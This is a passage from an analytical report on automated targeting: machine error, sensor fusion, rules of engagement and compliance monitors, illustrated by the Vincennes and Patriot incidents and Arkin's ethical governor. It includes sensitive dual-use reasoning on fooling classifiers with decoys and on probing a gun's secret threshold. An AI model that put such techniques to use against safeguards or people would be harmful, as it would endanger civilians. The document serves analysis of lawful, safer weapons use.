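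A commander also needs to be able to assess the basis for a system's judgment. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* holds that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, the methods, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations. A score of 0.96 on its own provides none of this information. Responsible Statecraft argues that the law assumes an attacker can state the facts behind the belief that a target is lawful, which nobody can do if the software's reasoning is hidden. A long record of success is a reason to trust a system, but the current target may differ from past cases in a way that only the system's reasons would reveal.

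The standard may change as machines improve. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* notes that the reasonable commander test is relatively subjective and gives commanders wide discretion, but finds that the law is evolving as armed forces adopt AI. Thorne's moral point about commanders who leave helpful software switched off could then become a legal one.

### Mistakes no person would make

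French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Her example is a summer camp that used facial recognition to pick out photographs of each family's child. Of the six photographs the software gave her, four showed her daughter, one showed a child who looked nothing like her, and one showed only trees and other objects. French found 61 photographs of her daughter, and could tell from some that the girl was unwell. She calls the case unscientific, but it shows how a system can be right about two-thirds of what it selects and still make an error that no reasonable person could have made.

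Such errors can reveal that the correct answers were partly luck. In an experiment that French describes, researchers deliberately trained a program on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The program learned to recognise snow, so it classified most new pictures correctly as long as the wolves in them stood in snow. Many of the graduate students who examined its results trusted it until they learned what it was doing. A targeting system with the same flaw could do well in a winter trial and fail in spring. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that no set of test data can cover everything that happens in battle, so testers can't count on finding the flaw before the system is used.

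Civilians can also take steps to protect themselves from human mistakes. Drivers approaching a checkpoint slow down, switch on the inside light and keep both hands on the wheel, because they know what frightens soldiers. They can't take similar precautions with a machine that reacts to the pattern of a tarpaulin. An enemy who discovers the pattern could use it to make the machine fire on civilians. French cites students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who altered a model turtle so that Google's image software identified it as a rifle.

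The errors may also fall on some people far more than others. Suppose that 98 of the 980 civilian vehicles in the earlier example belong to a minority who drive an unusual make of van, and that the ten vehicles the machine wrongly marks are all among those vans. The machine still makes half as many mistakes as the person overall, but it wrongly marks about 10 per cent of the minority's vehicles. If the person's errors are spread evenly, the person wrongly marks about 2 per cent of them.

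A death caused by a strange error is no worse for the victim than one caused by an ordinary error. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the conditions of the war, and did not concentrate the danger on one group, the oddness of its remaining errors would be a weak reason to prefer the soldiers. People also make mistakes that a machine might not, such as shooting a man holding a shoe because they are frightened. Odd errors matter mainly because they suggest that the low error rate may not last when the season, the enemy or the traffic changes.

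Machine errors may also be becoming less strange. French's examples of the turtle and the wolves are about a decade old. Kang and colleagues found that models that read the picture and question together, as current chatbots do, tended to fail on the same items as people who had time to look, more than their accuracy alone would predict. Each model still correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people with time got wrong, and individual models missed as many as 353 that those people got right. But of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models of this type. When one model made an odd mistake, most of the others usually did not make the same one, so a second model might catch some of these mistakes. A person might catch more, since anyone who looked at the camp's picture of trees would have seen at once that there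 was no child in it.

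## What combining sensor data adds and where it fails

A second sensor, like a second model, can catch the first one's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. At the checkpoint, the mast camera, the drone, a radar and an intercepted phone call may provide evidence about the same truck. Sensor fusion combines such data into one estimate of what is present and where. It can find vehicles that each sensor alone would miss, but it can also produce near-certainty from one weak clue, and the screen may show the same confidence figure in both cases.

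### From separate readings to one picture

Suppose the radar, the drone's thermal camera and the mast camera each pick up something on the road. To combine them, software has to do five things:

1. **Align the readings in time and place.** Each sensor has its own clock, viewpoint and resolution. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers almost 17 metres a second, so if two clocks differ by half a second, the truck appears about 8 metres out of place. In a queue, that may be where the next vehicle is.
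2. **Decide which readings belong to the same object.** Engineers call this data association. Serakos (2014), in *On BMD Target Tracking*, a US Navy paper on missile defence, describes it as assigning observations to tracks, the running records of individual objects.
3. **Track the object.** Each new reading updates its position, speed and direction.
4. **Estimate its type and side.** Shape, heat, radio signals and past movements all provide evidence.
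5. **Build a picture of the situation.** The software relates the truck to the barrier, the bus in the queue and any other vehicles that seem to be moving with it.

The usual way to describe combining sensor data is the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research group. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) lists the model's levels, and the table applies them to the truck.

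| Level | Name | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signal assessment | A warm patch is moving across the thermal image |
| 1 | Entity assessment | It is a six-wheeled flatbed, 900 metres away |
| 2 | Situation assessment | It is approaching a barrier where a bus is waiting |
| 3 | Impact assessment | What would happen if it did not stop |
| 4 | Process assessment | Whether to point the drone's camera at the load |

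Researchers later proposed a further level for the person using the system. *Data Sensor Fusion In Digital Twin Technology For Enhanced Capabilities* (2025) also identifies a weakness in the model, which does not specify how uncertainty about one result should affect the others. If the software assigns only a 60 per cent probability at level 1 that the vehicle is a truck, its forecast at level 3 should be at least as uncertain.

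### Three ways of combining evidence

To track a truck, engineers commonly use a Kalman filter. It repeatedly predicts where the truck should be from its last known position and speed, then moves that prediction towards the new sensor reading. The more precise the reading, the further the estimate moves.

Suppose the filter predicts that the truck is 400 metres from the barrier, with a typical error of 10 metres, and the radar measures 412 metres, with a typical error of 5 metres. The filter weights each figure by one over the square of its error, which is 1/100 for the prediction and 1/25 for the radar. The radar therefore gets 80 per cent of the total weight, and the new estimate is 400 + 0.8 × 12 = 409.6 metres. Its typical error is about 4.5 metres, smaller than that of either figure alone.

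In traffic, the filter may receive several readings that could come from the truck. *State Estimation* (2026) describes a method that averages all the plausible readings, weighting each by the probability that it came from the truck. If a reading at 400 metres has a 70 per cent chance of being the truck and one at 420 metres has a 30 per cent chance, the weighted average is 406 metres. This avoids relying on a single reading, but there may be no vehicle at 406 metres.

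Software can use Bayes' rule to estimate what the object is. It converts the base rate to odds, then multiplies them by the strength of each piece of evidence. If 2 per cent of the vehicles on the road are military, the odds that this one is military are 1 to 49. Suppose three independent sensors give readings that favour "military" by 10 to 1, 8 to 1 and 5 to 1. Together they favour it by 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 to 1. The odds become 400 to 49, a probability of about 89 per cent, whereas the best sensor alone would give only 17 per cent. The combined probability is still below the 95 per cent attack threshold in the earlier example.

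A third approach is to train a network on examples to combine the sensor data. The network can merge the raw images, merge the features it extracts from each image, or run a separate detector on each image and merge the results. According to *Small Target Detection Based on Mask-Enhanced Attention Fusion* (2026), merging raw images keeps the most information, merging features can lose details and miss targets, and merging the detectors' results tends to count the same evidence twice.

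### How much fusion helps

In a recent experiment with camouflaged vehicles, combining sensor data clearly improved detection, but only with some methods. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, mounted three kinds of camera on a drone. One recorded heat, another 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, and the third polarisation, which varies with a surface's material and texture. The dataset has 3,726 scenes with jeeps and both metal and plastic versions of tanks and missile vehicles. The targets typically filled no more than about 0.03 per cent of the picture.

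The overall score in the table is mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding targets and for avoiding false marks.

| Method | Overall score | Share of targets found | Share of marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat camera alone | 73.1% | 52.2% | 87.3% |
| Spectral camera alone | 75.7% | 58.6% | 92.3% |
| Polarisation camera alone | 77.2% | 61.6% | 91.7% |
| All three images stacked | 78.3% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
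| Three existing fusion networks | 73.4% to 77.1% | 48.7% to 68.3% | 84.0% to 96.9% |
| Voting between three detectors | 82.7% | 70.4% | 89.9% |

The three existing networks, which merge features, all scored below the best single camera. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to images that did not line up exactly and to conflicting or redundant information. Their method gives each camera its own detector and accepts a target if at least two detectors mark the same place. If just one detector marks a place, the method accepts it only when that detector's confidence is above 0.75.

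Voting found more targets than the best single camera, but a slightly larger share of its marks were wrong, and it still missed about three targets in ten. The scenes averaged about one target each, so the share of wrong marks would probably be higher on a road where only one vehicle in fifty is military. The test scenes also came from the same collection as the training scenes, so performance may be worse in a new country or season.

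*M4-SAR* (2025) reports a gain of similar size from combining ordinary images with radar images, which raised the same kind of score by 5.7 per cent over single sources, with the largest gains in complex surroundings. But a system that learns to depend on two sensors may fail when it loses one. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (2026) criticises most fusion methods for assuming that extra data helps whenever it is available. With one sensor missing, the method it proposes beat others by up to 41.6 points, which suggests that some of the others perform very badly when cloud hides the ground from a camera or an enemy jams a radar.

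### One clue counted three times

The 89 per cent in the example depends on the three sensors being independent. Suppose instead that an informer says the truck is military. An analyst enters the tip in a database, a drone operator who has read the entry reports a suspicious truck, and a language model summarises both. The screen now shows three sources, but they all repeat one clue. If that clue multiplies the odds by 10, they become 10 to 49, a probability of only about 17 per cent. Agreement between sources also misled Ramos's platoon. It is strong evidence only if each source could have contradicted the others.

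Many sources overlap only partly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a bell curve. If *k* equally precise sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent sources:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Suppose three sources give the same reading, and each reading alone is 10 times as likely if the truck is military as if it is not. With the same 2 per cent base rate, the probability that the truck is military depends heavily on how correlated the sources are.

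| Correlation between errors | Worth this many independent sources | Probability that the truck is military |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% |

Position estimates have the same problem. If the radar reading of 412 metres reaches the Kalman filter again through the drone's network, the filter may treat it as new. The typical error then appears to fall from 4.5 metres to 3.3, even though no new measurement has been made. This false confidence can spread through a network whose members pass on each other's conclusions. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) compares this to a rumour, and explains that exact methods prevent it by tracking the origin of every piece of information.

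*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that members of a network share their new information instead of their full conclusions where possible. If nobody knows how much information two estimates share, a cautious method called covariance intersection avoids false confidence. Given two position estimates that each have a typical error of 5 metres, it keeps the calculated error at 5 metres, whereas treating them as independent would reduce it to about 3.5. If the estimates were in fact independent, the method discards real information. Engineers can also check whether actual errors are larger than the software predicted. This is easier for positions, which they can test against the next reading, than for a label such as "military", which nobody may ever confirm.

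Language models also combine reports, and they differ greatly in how well they account for reports that share a source. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 invented cases, each with six reports from two sources, and told them how strongly reports from the same source were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as about 2.9 separate reports.

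Telling the models to count each source only once was not a reliable fix. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, it made Haiku and both stronger models less accurate because they ignored useful evidence. Opus and Sol can evidently do the calculation when told how much the reports overlap, but intelligence reports rarely include this information, and the experiment did not test whether the models could work it out themselves.

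### Mixed-up objects, old records and decoys

Accurate readings can produce a false picture if software joins them to the wrong object. Suppose the radar detects a speeding truck, and the thermal camera detects a hot load on the truck behind it. If the software merges these readings, the screen shows a speeding truck with a hot load, which does not exist. Wang and colleagues match the boxes marking targets in each camera's image by how much they overlap, and enlarge the boxes around very small targets to allow for misalignment. That is sensible for a lone vehicle in a field, but in a queue a larger box is more likely to overlap the next vehicle.

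Old records cause a different problem. A Kalman filter's estimate of a truck's position becomes less certain when there are no new readings, as it should, because a truck at 60 kilometres an hour can travel two kilometres in two minutes. A database entry about a building usually isn't adjusted for age, so after ten years it can look as certain as on the day an analyst wrote it, even if the barracks it describes is now a clinic. The age of the records is also an issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

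An enemy can also deliberately cause different sensors to make the same mistake. A camera and a thermal sensor normally make different mistakes, but a plastic tank with a heater inside could fool both. Multiplying their evidence would then be wrong, because both errors would have the same cause. A sensor that measures something the enemy did not imitate may reveal the decoy, although the enemy can respond with a better one. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that polarisation can help to separate metal targets from non-metallic decoys.

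All these failures are harder to notice if the display shows only a score such as "military, 89 per cent". The display should also show how many independent sources the evidence comes from and how old it is.

### The Vincennes crew misread good data

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner, which had some 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner was climbing in its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code throughout.

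The mistake began when an operator attributed a signal to the wrong aircraft. Warships use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query to approaching aircraft, whose equipment answers automatically. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area he was querying stayed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew on. He received a reply in a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground whose signal reached the ship because of unusual weather. He thought the reply came from the airliner and reported a possible F-14.

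The ship's Aegis combat system, which matched codes to tracks automatically, never linked the military code to the airliner. But another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the commanders' large screen, which could not show altitude. An operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to fit the evidence to what he expected, a habit Arkin calls scenario fulfilment. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him.

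The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. They also ruled out a mix-up of tracks between ships, which is evidence against Fleischman's claim that a software error was partly to blame. A machine in the crew's place would have had mostly accurate data, but its decision would have depended on its rules for unidentified aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, arguing that the crew would have classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, because it was flying towards the ship during a battle and not answering warnings.

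The captain of another US warship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. He noted its altitude, the lack of any military radar signal, and how far from his ship it would pass. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading straight for him and he was not under attack. But much of the evidence he used was also available on the Vincennes, where one officer had said the contact might be a commercial aircraft.

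The US military was investigating itself, so its conclusion that nobody was culpable deserves more caution than the data from the tapes.

### The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several failures combined:

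- The classification criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
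- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had performed well against its intended targets. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so this was roughly one wrongful engagement per 20,000 sorties, but the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets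 in these figures.

The same numbers show why a missing IFF reply was weak evidence. If, hypothetically, friendly aircraft failed to answer one query in a hundred and enemy missiles never answered, a missile would be 100 times more likely than a friendly aircraft to stay silent. But with about 4,500 friendly sorties for every missile, a silent object would still be about 45 times more likely to be friendly. The actual failure rate may have been higher, since the Defense Science Board says the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in earlier exercises. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight path, and the criteria for judging it were too broad.

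The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would help only if they also had more information. The Tornado's radar track, its symbol on the screen and the lack of an IFF reply all reached the crew through the Patriot system, so studying the display more carefully might not have revealed the error. A link to other units' tracks could have revealed it, but the board found that US air-defence systems were still a long way from sharing and matching tracks reliably.

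The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their system more, and the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less, so a general instruction to trust or distrust the system would have made one of the mistakes more likely. Both crews needed to check their first conclusion against evidence that the original error had not affected. The Vincennes crew had that evidence on their consoles but did not use it, while the Patriot crew lacked it.

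### Detecting civilians

Fusion can also prevent attacks by showing that civilians are near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software from Palantir, the company behind much of the Pentagon's Maven system. The software searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other protected places. The user sets the search distance and chooses the sources, but the software always includes the No Strike List, a US catalogue of civilian facilities. The list can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. AI tools can also flag signs of people moving through the area, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each one.

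Wang and colleagues' software normally requires two cameras to agree before it marks a target, which keeps false marks down. But for a decision about whether to hold fire, one credible sign of civilians should be enough to prompt a closer look. Suppose three independent detectors each pick up civilians in 60 per cent of occupied buildings and give a false alarm in 10 per cent of empty ones.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Occupied buildings that raise one | Empty buildings that raise one |
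|---|---|---|
| At least two detectors agree | 65% | 3% |
| Any one detector is enough | 94% | 27% |

The second rule would miss far fewer civilians, but it would delay attacks on about a quarter of the empty buildings. Even then, 6 per cent of occupied buildings would trigger no alarm. In practice the share could be higher, because the detectors may all miss the same people, such as a family sheltering in a cellar with their phones switched off. Officers should therefore treat the absence of an alarm as weaker evidence than an alarm.

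Military experts disagree about how useful such tools would be in a large war. Deptula, the retired general, welcomes them for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but thinks they would not apply in a war with China, where US forces might face thousands of targets a day and the most important commanders would be in deep bunkers away from civilians. A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that speed would put civilians at much higher risk in such a war, and that jamming could divert weapons onto them. This concern seems well founded, because many targets would not be deep bunkers. But the tools Palantir describes check the area around the intended target, so they would not protect people where a jammed missile lands.

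Detecting civilians also doesn't protect them unless commanders act on the warning. According to the magazine, Israel reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for an attack on a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Israel says its decisions comply with the law. Even a perfect count of the people in a building would not by itself have spared civilians if the expected deaths were within that limit.

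### What an object is and whether anyone may attack it

Whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that the available sensors do not measure. A flatbed truck looks much the same whether it is carrying fertiliser to a farm or to a bomb workshop. By Bayes' rule, a reading that is equally likely in both cases does not change the probability of either. If one such truck in 200 is on its way to a bomb workshop, the probability stays at one in 200 however many sensors are added that only confirm the truck's make and speed.

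The Vincennes inquiry met this limit when it considered how to judge an aircraft's intent. Its investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian air routes, and that even an airliner could carry out a suicide attack. They drafted a warning to Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". US forces would presume aircraft harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet or, in the case of small aircraft and helicopters, announced their intentions by radio. The investigators' superiors rejected the draft because they were already handling the matter through the international civil aviation body. The warning would have replaced a judgement about intent with a rule about altitude, which radar can measure, but an innocent aircraft at 13,000 feet would have remained under suspicion.

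A target's function can be just as hard to establish. A house may be a home, a command post or both, and its use can change overnight while the building looks the same. Surrender and injury also change a person's legal status, though the person still wears a uniform and often still has a weapon. Sparrow gives the extreme example of a sinking warship.

Better sensors can still narrow the gap. Radio traffic from the house is evidence of a command post, a truck that sits low on its springs is probably carrying something heavy, and a clear enough picture can show raised hands. This evidence helps because it differs depending on whether an attack would be lawful, whereas a sharper image of the truck's bonnet would look the same either way. Before adding another sensor, an army should ask which legally relevant fact it would help to establish. Sometimes the best evidence is how the driver responds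 to a signal to stop, and soldiers have to give the signal to get it.

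## Why rules of engagement are hard to write for a machine

If the driver ignores the signal to stop, the soldiers rely on their rules of engagement, and a machine at the barrier would need the same rules in a form it could apply. Armed forces usually keep the rules for real operations secret and train with published models, such as the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) offers a menu of sample rules that any country can adapt.

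### Who issues the rules and how they change

Governments issue rules of engagement, and so do bodies such as the UN, with their members' agreement. Operations staff draft them with legal advisers while planning a mission. The rules are binding orders in some countries and only guidance in others. Some last for years, such as the US military's standing rules, which date from 2005 and were still current when the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) came out.

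The law sets the outer limit, and rules of engagement can only be narrower. The law allows some attacks that will kill civilians, for example, but a commander may forbid any attack that is likely to kill a child. Under the Sanremo handbook's approach, a force may do only what a rule permits, apart from defending itself. These are some of its sample rules:

| Rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| 23 A | "Firing of warning shots is prohibited." |
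| 23 C | "Firing of warning shots to compel compliance with (SPECIFY instructions) is permitted." |
| 30 A | "Attack on declared hostile forces and other military objectives" is permitted inside an area that staff specify |
| 31 A | "Identification of a target must be by visual means." |

Staff replace each "SPECIFY" with details of the mission. An area on a map is easy to give to software, but "declared hostile forces" is harder.

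Rules also change during an operation. A commander who needs a new one sends a request with reasons, headquarters grants or refuses it, and a further message puts the decision into effect. In the handbook's example, a naval force enforcing sanctions requests one rule allowing it to use deadly force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and another allowing it to enter a neighbouring country's waters to stop smugglers. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action.

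The opening paragraph of the sample reply mistakenly authorises rule 20 C, which was already in force, while the list below it authorises 20 D, the rule the commander had requested. An officer would realise that headquarters meant 20 D, but a program that read only the opening paragraph would leave the force without its new rule.

### Positive identification

Rules of engagement often require positive identification, a set degree of certainty about what a target is before anyone attacks it. The handbook lets staff require either visual identification or a chosen number of methods from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals, identification friend or foe (IFF), and a track's origin and behavior.

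Software can easily count the methods used to identify a target, but the count can be misleading. Suppose the rules had required the crew of the USS Vincennes to use two methods, IFF and the track's origin and behaviour. The crew would have believed they had met both requirements, because they had linked a military code to an aircraft that took off from a partly military airport and flew towards them. A rule requiring visual identification would probably have saved the airliner. But a crew that must wait until they can see an attacking jet may have too little time left to stop it.

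### Turning hostile intent into a test

The rule that matters most at the checkpoint permits force against someone who shows hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent attack. Cole and colleagues require both the capability and the intention to attack, judged from everything known at the time. They list possible signs, including aiming a weapon, coming within range, passing on targeting information and ignoring a warning, but caution that "there is no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine hostile intent". Soldiers may use force only if other measures have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough.

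A programmer has to write a checklist anyway. A first attempt for the gun at the barrier might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Test the software could run | Innocent truck that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The vehicle is heavy enough to break the barrier | Any loaded truck |
| Intention | It has not stopped after a siren, a flare and a warning shot | One whose brakes have failed |
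| Imminent attack | It is within 50 metres and moving faster than 30 kilometres an hour | One that is braking hard |
| Nothing less will do | The gun has used every warning | One whose driver does not understand the warnings |

A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour that starts to brake 60 metres from the barrier, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, is still doing about 48 kilometres an hour at the 50-metre line. The gun would therefore fire on it, even though it would have stopped about 32 metres short of the barrier. The programmer could add an exception for vehicles that are slowing down, but a bomber could then brake until he was past the line and accelerate.

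The same movement can also mean different things. The driver may be speeding because someone is shooting at him from behind, or soldiers may have heard an hour ago that militiamen stole a truck like this one. A programmer can add inputs for gunfire and theft reports, but not for circumstances nobody anticipated.

Some tests can cause the behaviour they are meant to detect. A warning shot may frighten a driver into accelerating. For encounters at sea, the handbook lists illuminating someone with radar as a possible sign of hostile intent, but also suggests illuminating an approaching vessel with fire-control radar to find out its intent. Two automated warships that followed both pieces of advice literally could each treat the other's test as a threat.

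Rules can also conflict. If the gun must fire a warning shot before it attacks, and rule 23 A bans warning shots on this mission, the gun can't attack at all. If the programmer drops the requirement, the gun attacks with less warning. The right choice depends on why the commander banned warning shots, and the rule doesn't include the reason.

Self-defence raises a further problem, because the right belongs to people. Under the handbook's scheme, an unattended gun would presumably count as property. Soldiers may defend property with deadly force only if a rule allows it or if losing the property would endanger someone's life. A driver who rams the gun may therefore not be a lawful target, although he would be if a soldier were standing beside it.

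An enemy can also study the conditions. Suppose the gun sounds its siren at any vehicle above a secret speed between 10 and 60 kilometres an hour. The enemy could send drivers through, halving the remaining range each time, and find the limit to within 2 kilometres an hour in five passes without anyone being shot. Enemies study soldiers' habits too, but crews differ, whereas the result from one gun would apply to every copy. Varying the limit at random would make it harder to predict, but would also put honest drivers in more danger, because they stay safe by learning what is expected at the checkpoint.

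### The ethical governor

In 2010 Arkin listed turning international law into a form that machines can use among the unsolved problems of his research. His laboratory's answer was the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
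2. An evidence generator turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
3. An interpreter compares the statements with every active prohibition, drawn from the law or the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. The interpreter then looks for an obligation. Unless at least one rule of engagement requires the attack, the robot does not fire.
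5. An estimator searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with acceptable civilian harm.
6. A gate between the software and the weapon opens only if the attack has passed every check. If a prohibition blocks it, the governor tells the operator which one.

Each rule has a plain description, a record of its origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical form. One prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

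The fourth step fits real rules of engagement badly. The handbook's sample rules prohibit or permit attacks, but none requires them. To make the governor work, an officer has to turn a permission into an order, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". This removes the discretion that Colonel Campbell used in Somalia when he chose not to fire on tanks with children inside.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation, with control software that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the map showed a cemetery, which it classed as a cultural landmark. It did not recognise the funeral itself. The same rule would not have protected the soldiers if they had been burying a comrade in a field, but it would have protected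 a mortar crew firing from among the graves, even though such use could make the cemetery a lawful target.

In another test, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building, then found one that would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack.

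In the team's invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. The drone carried four missiles, which together would have had about a 59 per cent chance if their results were independent (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). But the program started with the most effective weapon and tried a weaker one only if it could not find an acceptable position, so it never compared the benefit of sparing the taxi with the lower chance of success. A commander might still have chosen the bomb, but she should have made that comparison.

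The largest gap comes before any of these steps, because the governor assumes that other software has correctly identified the target. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that no software at the time could do this in most situations. The governor would receive hostile intent as a single true-or-false statement, so the software producing that statement would still have to resolve all the difficulties at the checkpoint. The governor does help when the identification is uncertain, because it can withhold fire while the robot moves to get a better look.

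A companion program, the ethical adaptor, restricts a robot that has done unexpected harm. It keeps a running score called guilt, though the designers do not suggest that the robot feels any. After each strike, the program adds:

*a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* combines friendly deaths, civilian deaths and any civilian harm beyond what the target's importance allowed, *θ* is a threshold, and *a* is lower on more important missions. As the total rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. In the simulated test, a helicopter dropped a bomb that was expected to kill no civilians, and ground forces then reported two civilian deaths.

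In that test *a* was 0.75 and the maximum score was 100. If *β* − *θ* were 80, the strike would add 60 to the score. On a more important mission, with *a* at 0.25, it would add only 20, so the same deaths would restrict the robot much less. The designers say they chose the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders. The score could stop a faulty machine from repeating its mistakes, but only after people had died and someone had counted the deaths.

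The US Army funded the research. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use it.

### Limits on place, time, type and number

Commanders can avoid some of these problems by giving the machine a simpler task. Arkin writes that a robot soldier must act only in support of a mission people have assigned. The ICRC wants limits on where, for how long and how often an autonomous weapon may attack.

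Limiting the type of target helps because it can remove the question of intent. Self-defence depends on what someone is doing, but Rule 30 A lets soldiers attack members of a declared hostile force because of who they are, unless they have surrendered or are otherwise protected. A machine that attacks only the enemy's tanks needs to recognise them, but it doesn't need to work out whether they are about to fire. The handbook also counts civilians who take a direct part in hostilities as a declared hostile force, so a commander adapting the rule for a machine should remove them, which would bar the machine from attacking the truck at the checkpoint.

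A time limit reduces the number of civilians exposed to the machine. If 30 civilian vehicles pass the checkpoint each hour and the gun wrongly fires on 20 in every 10,000, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is about 21 per cent over four hours and about 1 per cent over ten minutes. The limit doesn't make the gun more accurate, so it is useful only if the commander can predict when the gun will be needed.

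Limiting the number of attacks protects against errors shared by all copies of a program. In the earlier example, an unusual haze caused 100 guns running one program to fire wrongly on the same day. If the guns shared a limit of three attacks before someone had to review them, the haze would cause three wrongful engagements instead of 100. A shared limit would need reliable radio links, and an enemy could use it up by sending three decoys before the real attack.

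Software can apply all these limits without interpreting anything, but the commander still has to foresee what will happen within them, such as a market filling the road.

### Legal checks in combat software

The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes monitors built into some newer combat aircraft software. If the software that flies and directs a drone goes outside the limits engineers have tested, the monitor switches it to a safer mode or returns control to a person. The software also keeps records that lawyers can use in legal reviews of the weapon.

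In February 2026, a drone flew for four hours under Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands and could intervene while the software carried them out. This arrangement leaves the legal judgement with the operator, but the operator may have to supervise several aircraft at once, at a pace that leaves little time for that judgement.

In another test, in April, an aircraft switched in flight between software from three companies. The US Air Force wants switching to be easy so that it does not depend on one supplier. But if each company encodes "hostile intent" differently, changing the software also changes the rule. Armed forces could prevent this by keeping the rules in a separate monitor that stays in place when the software changes.

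A monitor works well for limits that engineers can measure, such as a boundary or a locked weapon. It cannot determine whether an attack inside the boundary is lawful unless someone has already reduced that judgement to a measurement. The Lieber Institute also warns that jamming can disrupt the sensor data, that companies may not let the government fully examine their code, and that frequent updates make it hard to keep records current.

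### Language models that read the rules

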